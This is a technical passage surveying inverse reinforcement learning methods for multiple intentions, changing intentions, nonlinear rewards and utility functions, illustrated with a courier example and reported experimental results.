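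The record shows that the couriers differ. A courier who independently has an 80 per cent chance of picking the dry corridor on each trip makes the same choice ten times in a row with probability 0.8¹⁰ + 0.2¹⁰, or 10.7 per cent. Ten such couriers would all do this in about two of every ten billion samples.

This evidence depends on knowing who made each trip. If 100 couriers made one trip each, the learner would expect 80 dry trips and 20 wet ones whether the couriers were identical or of two kinds, and recording more couriers would not help. With two trips each, the learner can measure the shares of couriers who made zero, one or two dry trips. These shares add up to 1, so only two are independent. But a model with two kinds of courier has three unknowns: the proportion of one kind and the rate at which each kind takes the dry corridor. Three trips per courier give three independent shares,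 which is enough, and K kinds need at least 2K − 1 trips per courier.

### EM over intentions

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, treat the missing labels as hidden data and estimate them with EM. They had surveillance in mind, for example at a train station, where some people buy tickets and go to their trains while others wait to meet passengers. The designer chooses the number of intentions, K. Each intention j has reward weights w_j, a Boltzmann policy π_j that follows from them, and a prior probability ρ_j. The E step computes the probability that intention j produced trajectory i, often called its responsibility:

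z_ij = ρ_j Π π_j(a|s) / Σ ρ_l Π π_l(a|s)

The products run over the steps of the trajectory and the sum over all intentions l. The M step sets each prior to the average responsibility, ρ_j = Σ z_ij / N for N trajectories, and then solves a weighted IRL problem for each intention:

w_j = argmax over w of Σ z_ij ln P(trajectory i | w)

A trajectory with a responsibility of 0.3 therefore counts as three tenths of a demonstration. If the M step uses maximum entropy IRL, the gradient is the usual difference between observed and predicted features, with each trajectory's contribution multiplied by z_ij.

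For the ten couriers, each courier's ten trips form one trajectory. The search starts with equal priors and weak guesses that couriers with intention A take the dry corridor on 60 per cent of trips and those with intention B on 40 per cent. A courier with ten dry trips then belongs to A with probability 0.6¹⁰/(0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰), or 98 per cent, and a courier with ten wet trips belongs to B with the same probability. After one M step, A has a prior of 79 per cent, and the estimated share of trips through the dry corridor is 99.6 per cent for A and 6 per cent for B. Further rounds push these shares towards 100 and 0 per cent. The reward differences then grow without limit, because no finite difference makes a Boltzmann courier perfectly consistent, so the learner needs a prior on the rewards or a cap on the number of rounds.

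EM's result depends on its starting point. If both intentions start with identical weights, EM divides every courier between them in the same proportions and ends with two copies of the averaged reward. If the learner has only one trip per courier, EM moves from starting dry shares of 60 and 40 per cent to 86 and 73 per cent in one round, then stops. Other starting points lead to different shares that fit equally well.

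In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) cluster the demonstrations by their features and start EM from those clusters, which reduces the risk of a poor local optimum. They prove that this warm start already gives nearly optimal rewards if the kinds of behaviour are sufficiently separated. In their experiments, it significantly improved the clustering. They also used their methods to find distinct driving styles in a large set of GPS records.

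Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tested EM on a 5 × 5 grid with puddles, using 12 trajectories from two experts, one who avoided the puddles and one who ignored them. With K set to 5, EM produced two distinct policies and three copies. It assigned the clear-cut trajectories correctly and split the ambiguous ones between clusters. For example, after the first round it gave one trajectory from the expert who ignored puddles a 30 per cent probability of belonging to the other expert, because the route would have suited either. *Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Intention, Unlabeled, and Overlapping Demonstrations* argues that earlier methods for unlabelled data cannot learn the right rewards from demonstrations that several intentions share.

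The learned intentions can also help the learner act for someone new. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compute the probability of each intention from that person's behavior so far, average the reward functions weighted by those probabilities, and find the best policy for the average. This policy has the highest expected value, for the same reason that Ramachandran and Amir could plan with the mean of a posterior.

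If a new courier makes one wet trip, the probability of the wet-corridor intention rises to 97 per cent, given the differences of 5 and −5 from above and priors of 80 and 20 per cent. The merged difference falls from 3 to −4.7, and a robot that carries this courier's parcels would switch to the wet corridor. A learner with one pooled reward would only revise its estimate from 1.39 to 1.34 and stay in the dry corridor. The averaging requires rewards on a common scale. With a fixed temperature, the learner infers the largest rewards for the people who behave most consistently, so they carry the most weight, whether or not they care more.

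In a second test, a person drove a simulated car on a busy highway in four styles, which differed in whether the driver avoided or sought collisions and whether the driver minded leaving the road. The learner then had to act for a driver who avoids collisions but does not mind leaving the road. EM with six clusters earned much more reward than a learner that used only this driver's own trajectory, and more than one that pooled all the drivers. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tried seven methods in the M step, and the two that maximize likelihood worked best. One person imitated all four styles, so the styles probably differed more sharply than those of real drivers.

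### Shared priors and an unknown number of intentions

EM with a fixed K assumes that people fall into a few groups and that everyone in a group has the same reward function. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) instead uses structured priors that express how closely the experts or tasks are related. Each demonstration has its own reward function, drawn from a common prior. The model covers both one expert performing different tasks and different experts attempting the same task.

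A common prior can carry over to a new person both the average behaviour of earlier people and how much they varied. Suppose earlier couriers suggest that everyone's dry share is close to 80 per cent, which a beta distribution with parameters 80 and 20 can express. One wet trip by a new courier lowers the estimate for that courier to 79 per cent. If most earlier couriers instead made nearly all dry trips or nearly all wet ones, a beta distribution with parameters 0.8 and 0.2 fits better. It has the same mean, but one wet trip lowers the estimate to 40 per cent. The prior does not sort the couriers into groups.

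A Dirichlet process forms groups without a fixed limit on their number. In 2012 Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, combined it with Bayesian IRL. Before looking at the behaviour in trajectory m, the model assigns it to a group with probabilities

P(existing group j) ∝ number of other trajectories in group j

P(new group) ∝ α

where α is a concentration parameter that the designer chooses. A new group draws its reward function from the reward prior. The posterior multiplies these probabilities by the likelihood of the trajectory under each reward function.

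Suppose α is 1, and eight couriers belong to a dry group and one to a wet group. When a tenth courier arrives, the prior probabilities are 80 per cent for the dry group, 10 for the wet group and 10 for a new one. If the tenth courier makes ten wet trips, the dry group becomes practically impossible. The probability of the wet group rises to 91 per cent and that of a new group falls to 9, assuming that every dry share is equally probable under a new reward. If the courier instead makes five trips of each kind, neither existing reward can explain them, and the model almost certainly opens a third group.

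The learner samples from the posterior in two alternating stages. It first proposes a new group for each trajectory and accepts it with a probability that depends on how well the new group's reward explains the behaviour. It then moves each group's reward a small step in the direction that increases the posterior, with random noise added. This avoids solving a complete IRL problem in every round, and in a grid test the method converged in much less time than EM.

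Choi and Kim compared the two methods in a simulated highway task with three drivers, each of whom supplied three short trajectories. They measured what they call expected value difference, which is inverse learning error for an optimal expert. The results are averages over ten sets of data:

| Method | Inverse learning error | Groups found |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Bayesian IRL for each trajectory | 0.52 | – |
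| EM with at most 3 intentions | 4.53 | 2.2 |
| EM with at most 6 intentions | 0.89 | 3.1 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform reward prior | 0.35 | 3.3 |
| Dirichlet process, normal reward prior | 0.36 | 3.1 |

EM had the largest error when its limit on the number of intentions equalled the true number of drivers. It often merged two drivers at a local optimum and had no spare intention to separate them. Even treating each trajectory separately worked better than merging trajectories from different drivers.

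They also recorded four styles of play in the video game Mario Bros, with three trajectories for each. The expert player collected coins and killed enemies, another player only collected coins, a third only killed enemies, and the last avoided both. The Dirichlet process found five groups. It placed one of the coin collector's trajectories with the expert's and split the enemy killer's trajectories between two groups whose rewards differed mainly in how strongly they discouraged collecting coins. EM mixed up more of the players, even after 100 restarts.

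With a Dirichlet process, the user chooses α instead of K. Before the learner sees any trips, α = 1 implies an average of 2.9 groups among ten couriers and 5.2 among 100, and the expected number keeps growing as couriers are added. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also removes the need to fix K in EM. In one version, the algorithm can move each trajectory to any current intention or to a new one, and it deletes intentions left with no trajectories.

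### Clustering without a model of the environment

Most of these methods solve the decision problem again for every candidate reward, which requires the dynamics. Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues, in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* (2020), need neither the dynamics nor any interaction with the environment. Their method is one of several based on policy gradients. If an expert's policy is optimal, a small change in the policy does not change its expected total reward, so the gradient of that total is zero under the right reward weights. The recorded trajectories are enough to estimate how each feature responds to such a change.

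Ramponi and colleagues turn this condition into a constrained likelihood for the reward weights and use the likelihood to assign agents to groups. They tested the method on simulated tasks and on data from a social network. The method groups agents, so the learner has to know which trajectories come from the same agent. In the courier data, this information distinguishes ten consistent people from ten random ones. The method also assumes that experts are optimal, so it does not suit individuals who mix the two corridors.

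In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) present CoMI-IRL, which groups trajectories by similarity of behaviour before learning a reward for each group. A transformer, a neural network that relates the steps of a sequence to each other, converts each trajectory into a list of numbers. Training makes these lists similar for segments and slightly altered versions of the same trajectory, and dissimilar for different trajectories. The method then links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours and treats each densely connected set of trajectories as a group, so the user does not have to specify K.

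Mone and colleagues tested CoMI-IRL on five simulated robots, with 100 demonstrations of each kind of behaviour. The main rival, Ess-InfoGAIL, learns groups and rewards together, needs K in advance, and received labels for a small number of demonstrations. The scores below are normalized mutual information, which is 1 when the groups match the true ones perfectly and close to 0 when they are unrelated:

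| Task | True number of modes | CoMI-IRL | Ess-InfoGAIL, true K | Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 12 | K-means on raw data, true K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Pusher | 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Walker2d | 3 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

The competing method scored much lower when given the wrong number of clusters, K. But K-means, a simple clustering algorithm that also needs K, scored perfectly on Pusher and Hopper when given the true number, so the learned representation mattered mainly on the other three tasks.

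In the Reacher task, a two-part arm must touch one of six targets. CoMI-IRL found 12 groups because the arm could reach each target with its elbow bent either way. Mone and colleagues count this as a discovery, since a user can then choose between the two postures. But the true reward depends only on the distance from the fingertip to the target, so the method split six reward functions into 12. They compared the learned rewards with the true ones using EPIC, a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1. On Reacher, the best average distance was 0.71 for single CoMI-IRL rewards and 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with six intentions. CoMI-IRL's distance fell to 0.54 only after they combined the two rewards for each target. On the other four tasks, the best version of CoMI-IRL came closer to the true rewards than Ess-InfoGAIL did.

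Demonstrators can have similar rewards without behaving similarly, and vice versa. Two couriers who dislike water but start from different doors take different routes, so a method that compares routes may separate them even though one reward explains both. Two other couriers may always take the dry corridor for different reasons, one to avoid water and the other to avoid a dog. A method that compares routes groups them together, and a method that compares rewards cannot separate them either until they are observed in a building with water but no dog.

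### Shared constraints with personal weights

People with different preferences often face the same restrictions. Drivers may prefer fast or scenic roads, for example, but none of them may drive through a wall. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, give each type of expert its own weights and all types one set C of forbidden states. A trajectory ζ that avoids C has probability

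P(ζ|C,w_k) = exp(w_k·f_ζ) / Z(C,w_k)

for an expert of type k, and any trajectory that enters C has probability zero. The sum Z covers only the allowed trajectories. Their method, MOCI, uses EM for the types and weights, and then looks for constraints among the states that no expert visited. It adds the state that raises the likelihood of all the demonstrations the most, and stops when the gain per trajectory falls below a threshold.

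Forbidding an unused state raises the likelihood because the model no longer assigns it any probability. Suppose the couriers' building has a third corridor that is short and dry, but nobody uses it. Both types of courier should like it at least as much as their usual corridor, so the model assigns it a probability of at least one half on each trip. Forbidding it raises the log-likelihood by at least ln 2, or 0.69, per trip. If the third corridor is instead long and wet, and the model assigns it a probability of 1 per cent, forbidding it raises the log-likelihood by only 0.01 per trip, and a threshold of 0.05 leaves it open.

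Shah and colleagues tested MOCI on a 6 × 6 grid, mixing ten trajectories from an expert who likes grass with ten from one who likes rocks. MOCI identified the water cells as forbidden and recovered each expert's main preference. It also marked some harmless cells as forbidden because neither expert had any reason to go there. On a smaller grid, its mean squared error for the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two methods that assume a single type of expert.

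A further test suggests that separating the types contributed little to this advantage. Over 50 random sets of demonstrations, MOCI's error was 0.0267 with one type and 0.0233 with two, with a spread of more than 0.03 in each case. The average log-likelihood per trajectory rose only from −203.73 to −203.70. Modelling two types may matter more when their preferences lead them to different parts of the environment. MOCI also needs K in advance, and it cannot represent a rule that people sometimes break, such as a speed limit.

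### Intentions that change within a demonstration

All the methods above attribute a whole trajectory to one intention. A courier who walks from the office to the post room, picks up a parcel and returns passes the same junction in both directions. If the state records only the courier's position, this trip can be optimal for a single reward only if both directions are equally good at the junction. The trip makes sense as a sequence of two subgoals, first reaching the post room and then returning to the office.

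In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Michini and How partition the observed state–action pairs into groups and give each group its own reward function. These reward functions can be much simpler than one that has to explain the entire demonstration, and searching for them is easier than searching the large space of complicated ones. The simplest kind specifies a single state that the expert is trying to reach. A nonparametric mixture model, of the same general kind as Choi and Kim's, determines the partition and the number of groups.

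A plain mixture model ignores the order of the observations, which contains useful evidence. Suppose a courier makes five dry trips followed by five wet ones. If the courier chooses at random with equal probability on each trip, this exact sequence has a probability of about 1 in 1,000, as does any other sequence of ten trips. Suppose instead that the courier has two intentions, always dry and always wet, is equally likely to start with either, and keeps the current one from trip to trip with probability 0.9. The sequence then requires one switch, and its probability is 0.5 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1, or 2.2 per cent, which is 22 times higher. If the trips had alternated between the corridors, the sequence would require nine switches, and random choice would explain it far better.

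*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* learns such transitions along with the rewards. In its example, a driver heading for lunch on the highway takes another route when an electronic toll comes into effect. No single reward function explains the whole trip, but each part is consistent with one. A transport authority would want to know the rewards and what triggers the switch.

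Much of the later work concerns animals. In 2022 Ashwood, Jha and Pillow published dynamic IRL, in which the reward is a weighted combination of maps of the environment and the weights drift smoothly over time. This suits thirst that builds up gradually. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* that it fits less well with evidence that mice switch between discrete strategies. Dynamic IRL also requires solving the Bellman equation separately for every time step.

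Hierarchical inverse Q-learning, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2024, uses a hidden Markov chain like the one in the courier example. It combines evidence from earlier and later steps by making a forward and a backward pass through each trajectory, so a single wet trip in a long series of dry ones need not count as a change of intention. The chance of a switch depends only on the current intention, so the model cannot represent a courier who gives up on the short corridor after the third blockage.

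SWIRL (Ke et al., 2025) lets switches depend on the animal's location and rewards depend on its recent history. It treats a sequence of recent locations as one state, so a history of two locations in a labyrinth with 127 locations requires 127², or 16,129, states.

Sheng and colleagues' own method, PRISM, uses a small recurrent neural network, which updates an internal memory at each step and so has no fixed limit on how far back it can look. At step i the network outputs a weight f_k for each intention k. The responsibility of the intention for the action a_i is

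f_k π_k(a_i|s_i) / Σ f_l π_l(a_i|s_i), summed over the intentions l

Given these responsibilities, EM updates the network and each reward function separately. The reward update has an exact solution if the learner knows or has estimated the dynamics.

To test the memory, Sheng and colleagues simulated an expert who heads for a goal but may give up and return to the start. The probability of giving up rises by 0.15 with each barrier the expert meets, up to 0.9. The data were 1,024 trajectories on a 5 × 5 grid. PRISM had the highest likelihood on held-out data, and its estimated intention changed after repeated encounters with barriers. When the expert was giving up, PRISM's average value error was 5.60, compared with 6.12 for hierarchical inverse Q-learning and 6.74 for a method with a single reward. When the expert was heading for the goal, the single-reward method had the lowest error, 2.06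 against PRISM's 2.40, which contradicts Sheng and colleagues' claim that PRISM had the lowest error under both intentions.

The main data come from ten thirsty mice that explored the labyrinth in the dark for seven hours. Water was available in one place, at most once every 90 seconds. With three intentions, PRISM found one for going to the water, one for returning to the entrance and one for wandering through the outer parts of the labyrinth. SWIRL had found similar modes. PRISM's held-out log-likelihood was −0.65, and SWIRL's was −0.73. PRISM also divided recordings of people operating a robot arm into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and small idle movements.

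These likelihoods call for some caution, because in the grid and labyrinth tests the network reads the current action before it outputs the weights for that step. Suppose a courier has only one intention and picks the dry corridor at random on 80 per cent of trips. The network could assign every dry trip to an "always dry" intention and every wet trip to an "always wet" one, and the combined model would then give each observed action a probability of nearly 1. Its log-likelihood would be almost 0 per trip, while the best prediction made before each trip would average −0.50. If Sheng and colleagues computed the held-out likelihoods with the same weights, part of PRISM's advantage could come from letting the network see the action it is meant to predict. A network that sees only the actions up to the previous step would provide a fairer test.

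Better prediction can be useful even when nobody can check the intentions. The THEMES method in Islam's thesis divides each trajectory into coherent stretches and learns a policy for each kind of stretch. It consistently outperformed both fixed-reward methods and other hierarchical methods on one set of student data and three sets of hospital records.

### Choosing the number of intentions

For the ten couriers, the likelihood gives a clear answer. With one intention the best log-likelihood of the 100 trips is −50.0. With two it is −5.0, and a third cannot raise it further, because two intentions already reproduce the proportions of entirely dry and entirely wet couriers. Real data rarely level off like this. Sheng and colleagues report these log-likelihoods on held-out data:

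| Intentions | Mouse labyrinth | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

They chose three intentions for the mice, partly because the task has two obvious goals and partly to compare their results with SWIRL. They say the likelihood plateaus from four intentions, but it was still rising at six, although more slowly. For the robot arm they chose four, because with five or more the segments became too short to interpret. Both choices are reasonable for summarising the behaviour, but they don't show that the mice have three goals or that the operators have four.

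Adding intentions to a model can improve its fit even if they do not correspond to separate goals. If people do not follow a Boltzmann policy exactly, or if the reward features are incomplete, an extra intention can compensate for part of the mismatch. Unrecorded context, such as rain on some days, can also make one intention look like several. A penalty on frequent switching reduces the number of short segments, but the designer has to set its strength.

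The harm from using the wrong number of intentions depends on the method and the purpose. The three spare copies in Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' grid did no harm because a merged reward weights copies by their combined probability. With too few intentions, the method has to fit one reward to different people, which caused EM's large error on the highway. The copies would mislead someone who wants to know how many goals an animal has, so the learner would have to merge intentions that predict the same behaviour.

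Even with the right number of intentions, the data don't name them, so a person has to decide which one to call "water" or "home". Each recovered reward also has the same ambiguity as a single reward. If couriers who enjoy the walk and couriers who would rather turn back both favour the dry corridor by 1.39, EM would put them in the same group. A learner could separate them only by observing the same people in another building, such as the one with the looped corridor.

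## Rewards that are nonlinear in their features, in the total return or in history

Even one person with one unchanging reward function may not fit a weighted sum of features. Suppose a wet floor costs the courier 2, but only when the courier is carrying a parcel. The reward depends on two simple features, wet and loaded, each of which is 0 or 1. Counting all four cases equally, the best linear fit by least squares is 0.5 − wet − loaded:

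| Floor | Courier | True reward | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Empty-handed | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wet | Empty-handed | 0 | −0.5 |
| Dry | Loaded | 0 | −0.5 |
| Wet | Loaded | −2 | −1.5 |

The fit is off by 0.5 in every case. It gives wetness a penalty of 1 for every courier, but the true penalty is 2 for a loaded courier and 0 for an empty-handed one.

A learner that fits behaviour instead of rewards makes the same mistake. Suppose the extra length of the dry corridor carries a known penalty of 1, and the courier is loaded on half of all trips. A Boltzmann courier at temperature 1 then takes the dry corridor on 27 per cent of empty-handed trips and 73 per cent of loaded ones. Maximum entropy IRL with a single weight for wetness can match only the average, 50 per cent. It therefore sets the penalty for wetness to 1 and predicts 50 per cent for both kinds of trip, however many demonstrations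 it is given.

Adding a feature "wet and loaded", which equals 1 when both are true and 0 otherwise, makes the reward linear again, because the reward is −2 times that feature. A reward that is nonlinear in simple features can therefore be linear in the right constructed features, and a learner that gets such a reward wrong is missing a feature, as in the barking dog example. A combination can require each feature to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, so 31 yes-or-no features give about 6 × 10¹⁴ combinations, too many to list in advance.

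Rewards can also be nonlinear in the total return or depend on history. In the first case, a courier may prefer a guaranteed bonus of 4 to an even chance of 10 or nothing, although the gamble pays 5 on average. In the second, the courier may earn a reward for reaching the door only after collecting the parcel. Both become ordinary decision processes if the state also includes the running total in the first case and a memory of past events in the second.

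### Boosting and regression trees

MMPBoost (Ratliff et al., 2007) constructs features by boosting, which adds simple classifiers one at a time to correct the remaining errors. It first fits a linear reward by maximum margin planning, an IRL method that makes the expert's path better than the alternatives by a margin. It then plans the best path for that reward, with a bonus for departing from the demonstration, and trains a small decision tree to distinguish the states on this path from those on the expert's path. The tree's output becomes a new feature, and the cycle repeats.

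For example, a courier might always use the wet corridor when empty-handed and the dry one when loaded. If the first linear reward sends every trip through the wet corridor, the planned and demonstrated paths differ only when the courier is loaded. A tree that splits on wetness and then on cargo can isolate being in the wet corridor while loaded, and a negative weight on the tree's output corrects the reward. LEARCH, published by Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell in 2009, generalizes this procedure. In each round, it fits a function that indicates where the reward should rise or fall, then moves the whole reward function a step in that direction.

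*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduces FIRL, which alternates between two steps. The first finds a reward for every state that makes the expert's actions optimal and stays as close as possible to what the current features can express. The second fits a regression tree to these rewards, splitting the states by their simple features until the states in each leaf have similar rewards. Each leaf corresponds to a conjunction such as "loaded and wet" and becomes a feature in the next round. Pruning the branches that hardly improve the fit removes irrelevant features.

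Levine and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated highway with many irrelevant features. In one task, the expert drives fast but does not speed in the right-hand lane:

| Method | Mispredictions | Distance from expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost, started with one relevant feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
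| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

Boosting made no difference here, because MMPBoost adds features but never removes irrelevant ones. When it started with only a relevant speed feature, its policy matched the expert's average speed but sometimes sped in the right-hand lane. Levine and colleagues suggest that MMPBoost's classifiers use too little information, since they compare only two paths while FIRL considers the entire state space. FIRL's developers designed this test, so it may favour their method.

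FIRL's weakness is its assumption that the expert acts optimally. If the courier takes the wrong corridor once, FIRL has to find a reward that makes the mistake optimal, and the tree may grow extra branches to fit it.

### Gaussian-process rewards

In 2011 Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, combined nonlinear rewards with a model of an imperfect expert. Their method, GPIRL, describes the reward with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. States with similar features tend to have similar rewards, and a kernel defines the similarity of two feature vectors x and x′:

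k(x,x′) = β exp( −½ Σ λ_k (x_k − x′_k)² ), summed over the features k

The number β sets how widely the rewards vary, and λ_k is the relevance weight of feature k. If λ_k is zero, states that differ only in that feature must have the same reward.

The learner fixes a set of feature vectors, called inducing points, and searches for their rewards u. The reward at any other state follows by interpolation, r = K_ru K_uu⁻¹ u, where the matrices K contain the kernel values between states and inducing points and among the inducing points themselves. The search maximizes

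ln P(D|r) − ½ uᵀK_uu⁻¹u − ½ ln|K_uu| + ln P(β,λ)

The first term is the maximum entropy likelihood of the demonstrations D, which allows for mistakes in them. The next two terms favour smooth rewards and simple kernels. The last is a prior that pushes the relevance weights of unneeded features towards zero.

If the inducing points are the four cases in the courier's table with their true rewards, and both relevance weights are 1, the interpolation also gives a reward for a half-wet floor. The penalty is 1.10 for a loaded courier and zero for an empty-handed one. A linear reward cannot express this, and a conjunction would need a threshold for what counts as wet.

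Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL on a grid called objectworld, where coloured objects are placed at random and 30 per cent of moves go in an unintended direction. The reward is negative near an object of the first colour, but positive if an object of the second colour is also close. Other colours do not affect the reward. With 16 or more eight-step demonstrations, GPIRL learned rewards that led to behaviour as good as the true reward did, and adding colours did not change this. Maximum entropy IRL and FIRL did worse throughout.

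On a simulated highway, the expert drove as fast as possible but slowed down near police vehicles. With binary features, GPIRL did only slightly better than the other methods on the original road, but much better on new ones. The other methods had apparently learned rewards that fitted the original road for the wrong reasons. GPIRL also did better with human demonstrations. Levine and colleagues report that MMPBoost and LEARCH consistently did worse than GPIRL, FIRL and maximum entropy IRL. They also say that they chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, and that maximum entropy IRL should do about as well as GPIRL when good features are available.

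A flexible reward takes more data to learn. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) compares a linear method with a Gaussian-process version. In its evaluation, the linear method needed fewer demonstrations when suitable features were known, while the Gaussian-process version worked with much poorer features.

The slowest part of GPIRL, apart from solving the decision problem, is inverting K_uu at every step of the search. The inversion time grows with the cube of the number of inducing points, so doubling the points makes it eight times longer. Osa and colleagues note that the choice of points also affects whether the solution can cover the true reward. Levine and colleagues used the states in the demonstrations plus some random ones. The search can stop at a local optimum, so they restarted it several times. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian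 Process* (2015) stacks Gaussian processes in layers to learn features as well as the reward.

### Logical features with a Bayesian prior

GPIRL's relevance weights show which features matter but not how they combine. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) returned to explicit conjunctions. Its method, BNP-FIRL, uses the Indian buffet process as a prior on them. The process is described as customers choosing among an unlimited number of dishes. Here the customers are the simple features and the dishes are conjunctions.

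The first feature starts a random number of conjunctions, α on average. The m-th feature joins each existing conjunction with probability equal to the number of earlier features in it divided by m, and starts α/m new conjunctions on average. For example, if "wet" is the first feature and starts a conjunction, "loaded", the second, joins it with probability one half. Each feature is negated with probability one half, and a separate switch can remove a feature from every conjunction. The learner samples conjunctions and weights from the posterior, using the Boltzmann likelihood of Bayesian IRL.

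On a 32 × 32 objectworld, BNP-FIRL described the reward with four features, while FIRL used 21. Two of the four were exactly the conjunctions in the true reward. The other two involved the distance to objects of a third colour, which has no effect on the true reward. The true penalty is twice the size of the bonus, but the learned penalty is 2.2 times the bonus near those objects and 1.3 times elsewhere.

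With optimal demonstrations, BNP-FIRL performed as well as GPIRL. It did better than GPIRL when the expert acted at random 20 per cent of the time, but slightly worse in the highway test. It beat FIRL in all three tests.

Choi and Kim also predicted 500 trips by ten taxis in San Francisco:

| Method | Turns predicted | Share of route predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Weights set by counting features | 83.8% | 43.4% |
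| Maximum entropy IRL | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Bayesian IRL with the simple features | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| BNP-FIRL | 86.3% | 48.7% |

Constructed features account for little of this gain. BNP-FIRL improves on Bayesian IRL with the simple features by 1.8 percentage points on routes, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.9. Six of the nine features it learned involve a single property, such as a hard left turn, so the drivers' rewards may have been almost linear in the simple features. One of the other three penalizes turning on a highway, except for the soft right turn onto an exit ramp.

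Readable features require a lot of computation. A 32 × 32 objectworld with four colours has 128 simple features. With four conjunctions, one sweep of the sampler revisits over 1,000 yes-or-no settings, and each change in the reward requires solving the decision problem again.

Much of the recent theory avoids the problem of constructing features. For example, the 2026 guarantees of Villin and colleagues and of Zolnouri and Cayci apply to rewards that are linear in known features. Neural networks can instead learn features from the raw state.

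### When no known feature explains a correction

All these methods start from a list of simple features, so they can't represent anything that can't be built from that list. For example, no combination of wetness and cargo can represent a dog. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) consider a robot that can get help from a person.

A delivery robot's reward may have only two features, the length and wetness of its path. If someone pushes the robot to the other side of a corridor to avoid a dog, the old and new paths may have the same length and wetness. They then earn the same reward under every choice of weights, so no choice explains the push. Fitting the weights to the push anyway would attribute the correction to the wrong feature. Earlier work on deep IRL suggested collecting demonstrations of the whole task in such cases and learning a new reward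 from the raw state.

Bobu and colleagues collect data about the missing feature alone, whereas an ordinary demonstration mixes the effects of all the features. The person guides the robot from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from beside the dog to the far end of the building. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a longer account of the approach, calls such a recording a feature trace. The feature's value should fall steadily along the trace, so a trace of 20 states implies 190 ordered pairs. The robot learns a function of the raw state that follows this order, adds it to its list of features and adapts the reward to include it.

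In experiments with a seven-jointed robot arm and a user study in simulation, Bobu and colleagues found that this method needed less data than deep IRL from the raw state and that the learned reward generalized better. The longer account extends the method to offline reward learning.

The saving depends on a person who knows which feature is missing and can demonstrate it in isolation. Someone who dislikes a route for reasons they cannot name would find it hard to produce a trace. The method also does not apply to old records, such as those of the taxi drivers, unless someone can still supply traces for the missing features.

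### A utility function over the total return

The courier who prefers a certain 4 to an even chance of 10 or nothing may accept the same gamble after a good day. If the courier values a total of y at √y and has earned nothing so far, the certain bonus is worth 2 and the gamble 1.58. With 100 already earned, the total is worth √104, or 10.20, with the certain bonus and an average of 10.24 with the gamble, so the courier gambles. If a learner's states record only the courier's position, both choices occur in the same state, and the learner has to treat them as indifference or error.

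Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, model such an expert as maximizing

E[ U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H) ]

over H steps, where U is an increasing utility function. A concave U describes an expert who avoids risk, a convex U one who seeks it, and a straight line the ordinary risk-neutral expert. They assume that the learner knows the rewards and has to find U. They leave open the harder problem of learning both, where a courier who avoids the gamble might dislike risk or simply dislike the corridor it involves.

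The expected utility can be written as a weighted sum:

E[U(total)] = Σ P(total = y) U(y), summed over the possible totals y

The values U(y) act as the weights, and the probabilities of the totals act as the feature expectations. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm TRACTOR-UL uses this correspondence. At each step, it computes the best policy for the current U and raises U at the totals that the expert reaches more often than that policy does. It then adjusts U to keep it increasing, with limited slope. A second algorithm, CATY-UL, checks a proposed U by calculating how far the expert's expected utility under it falls below that of the best policy.

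Demonstrations in one environment are consistent with a whole set of utilities, called the feasible set. With U(0) = 0, the courier's first choice shows only that U(4) is at least half of U(10), however often the courier repeats it. If nothing in the environment is random, the choices give no information about U. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utilities can fit the same behaviour yet share no optimal policy once the dynamics or the rewards change. Imitation can also fail in the original environment if the learner uses a wrong utility from the feasible set, because a policy that is nearly optimal for that utility can be far from optimal for the true one. Observing every optimal policy in every possible environment would identify U exactly, but no learner can collect such data.

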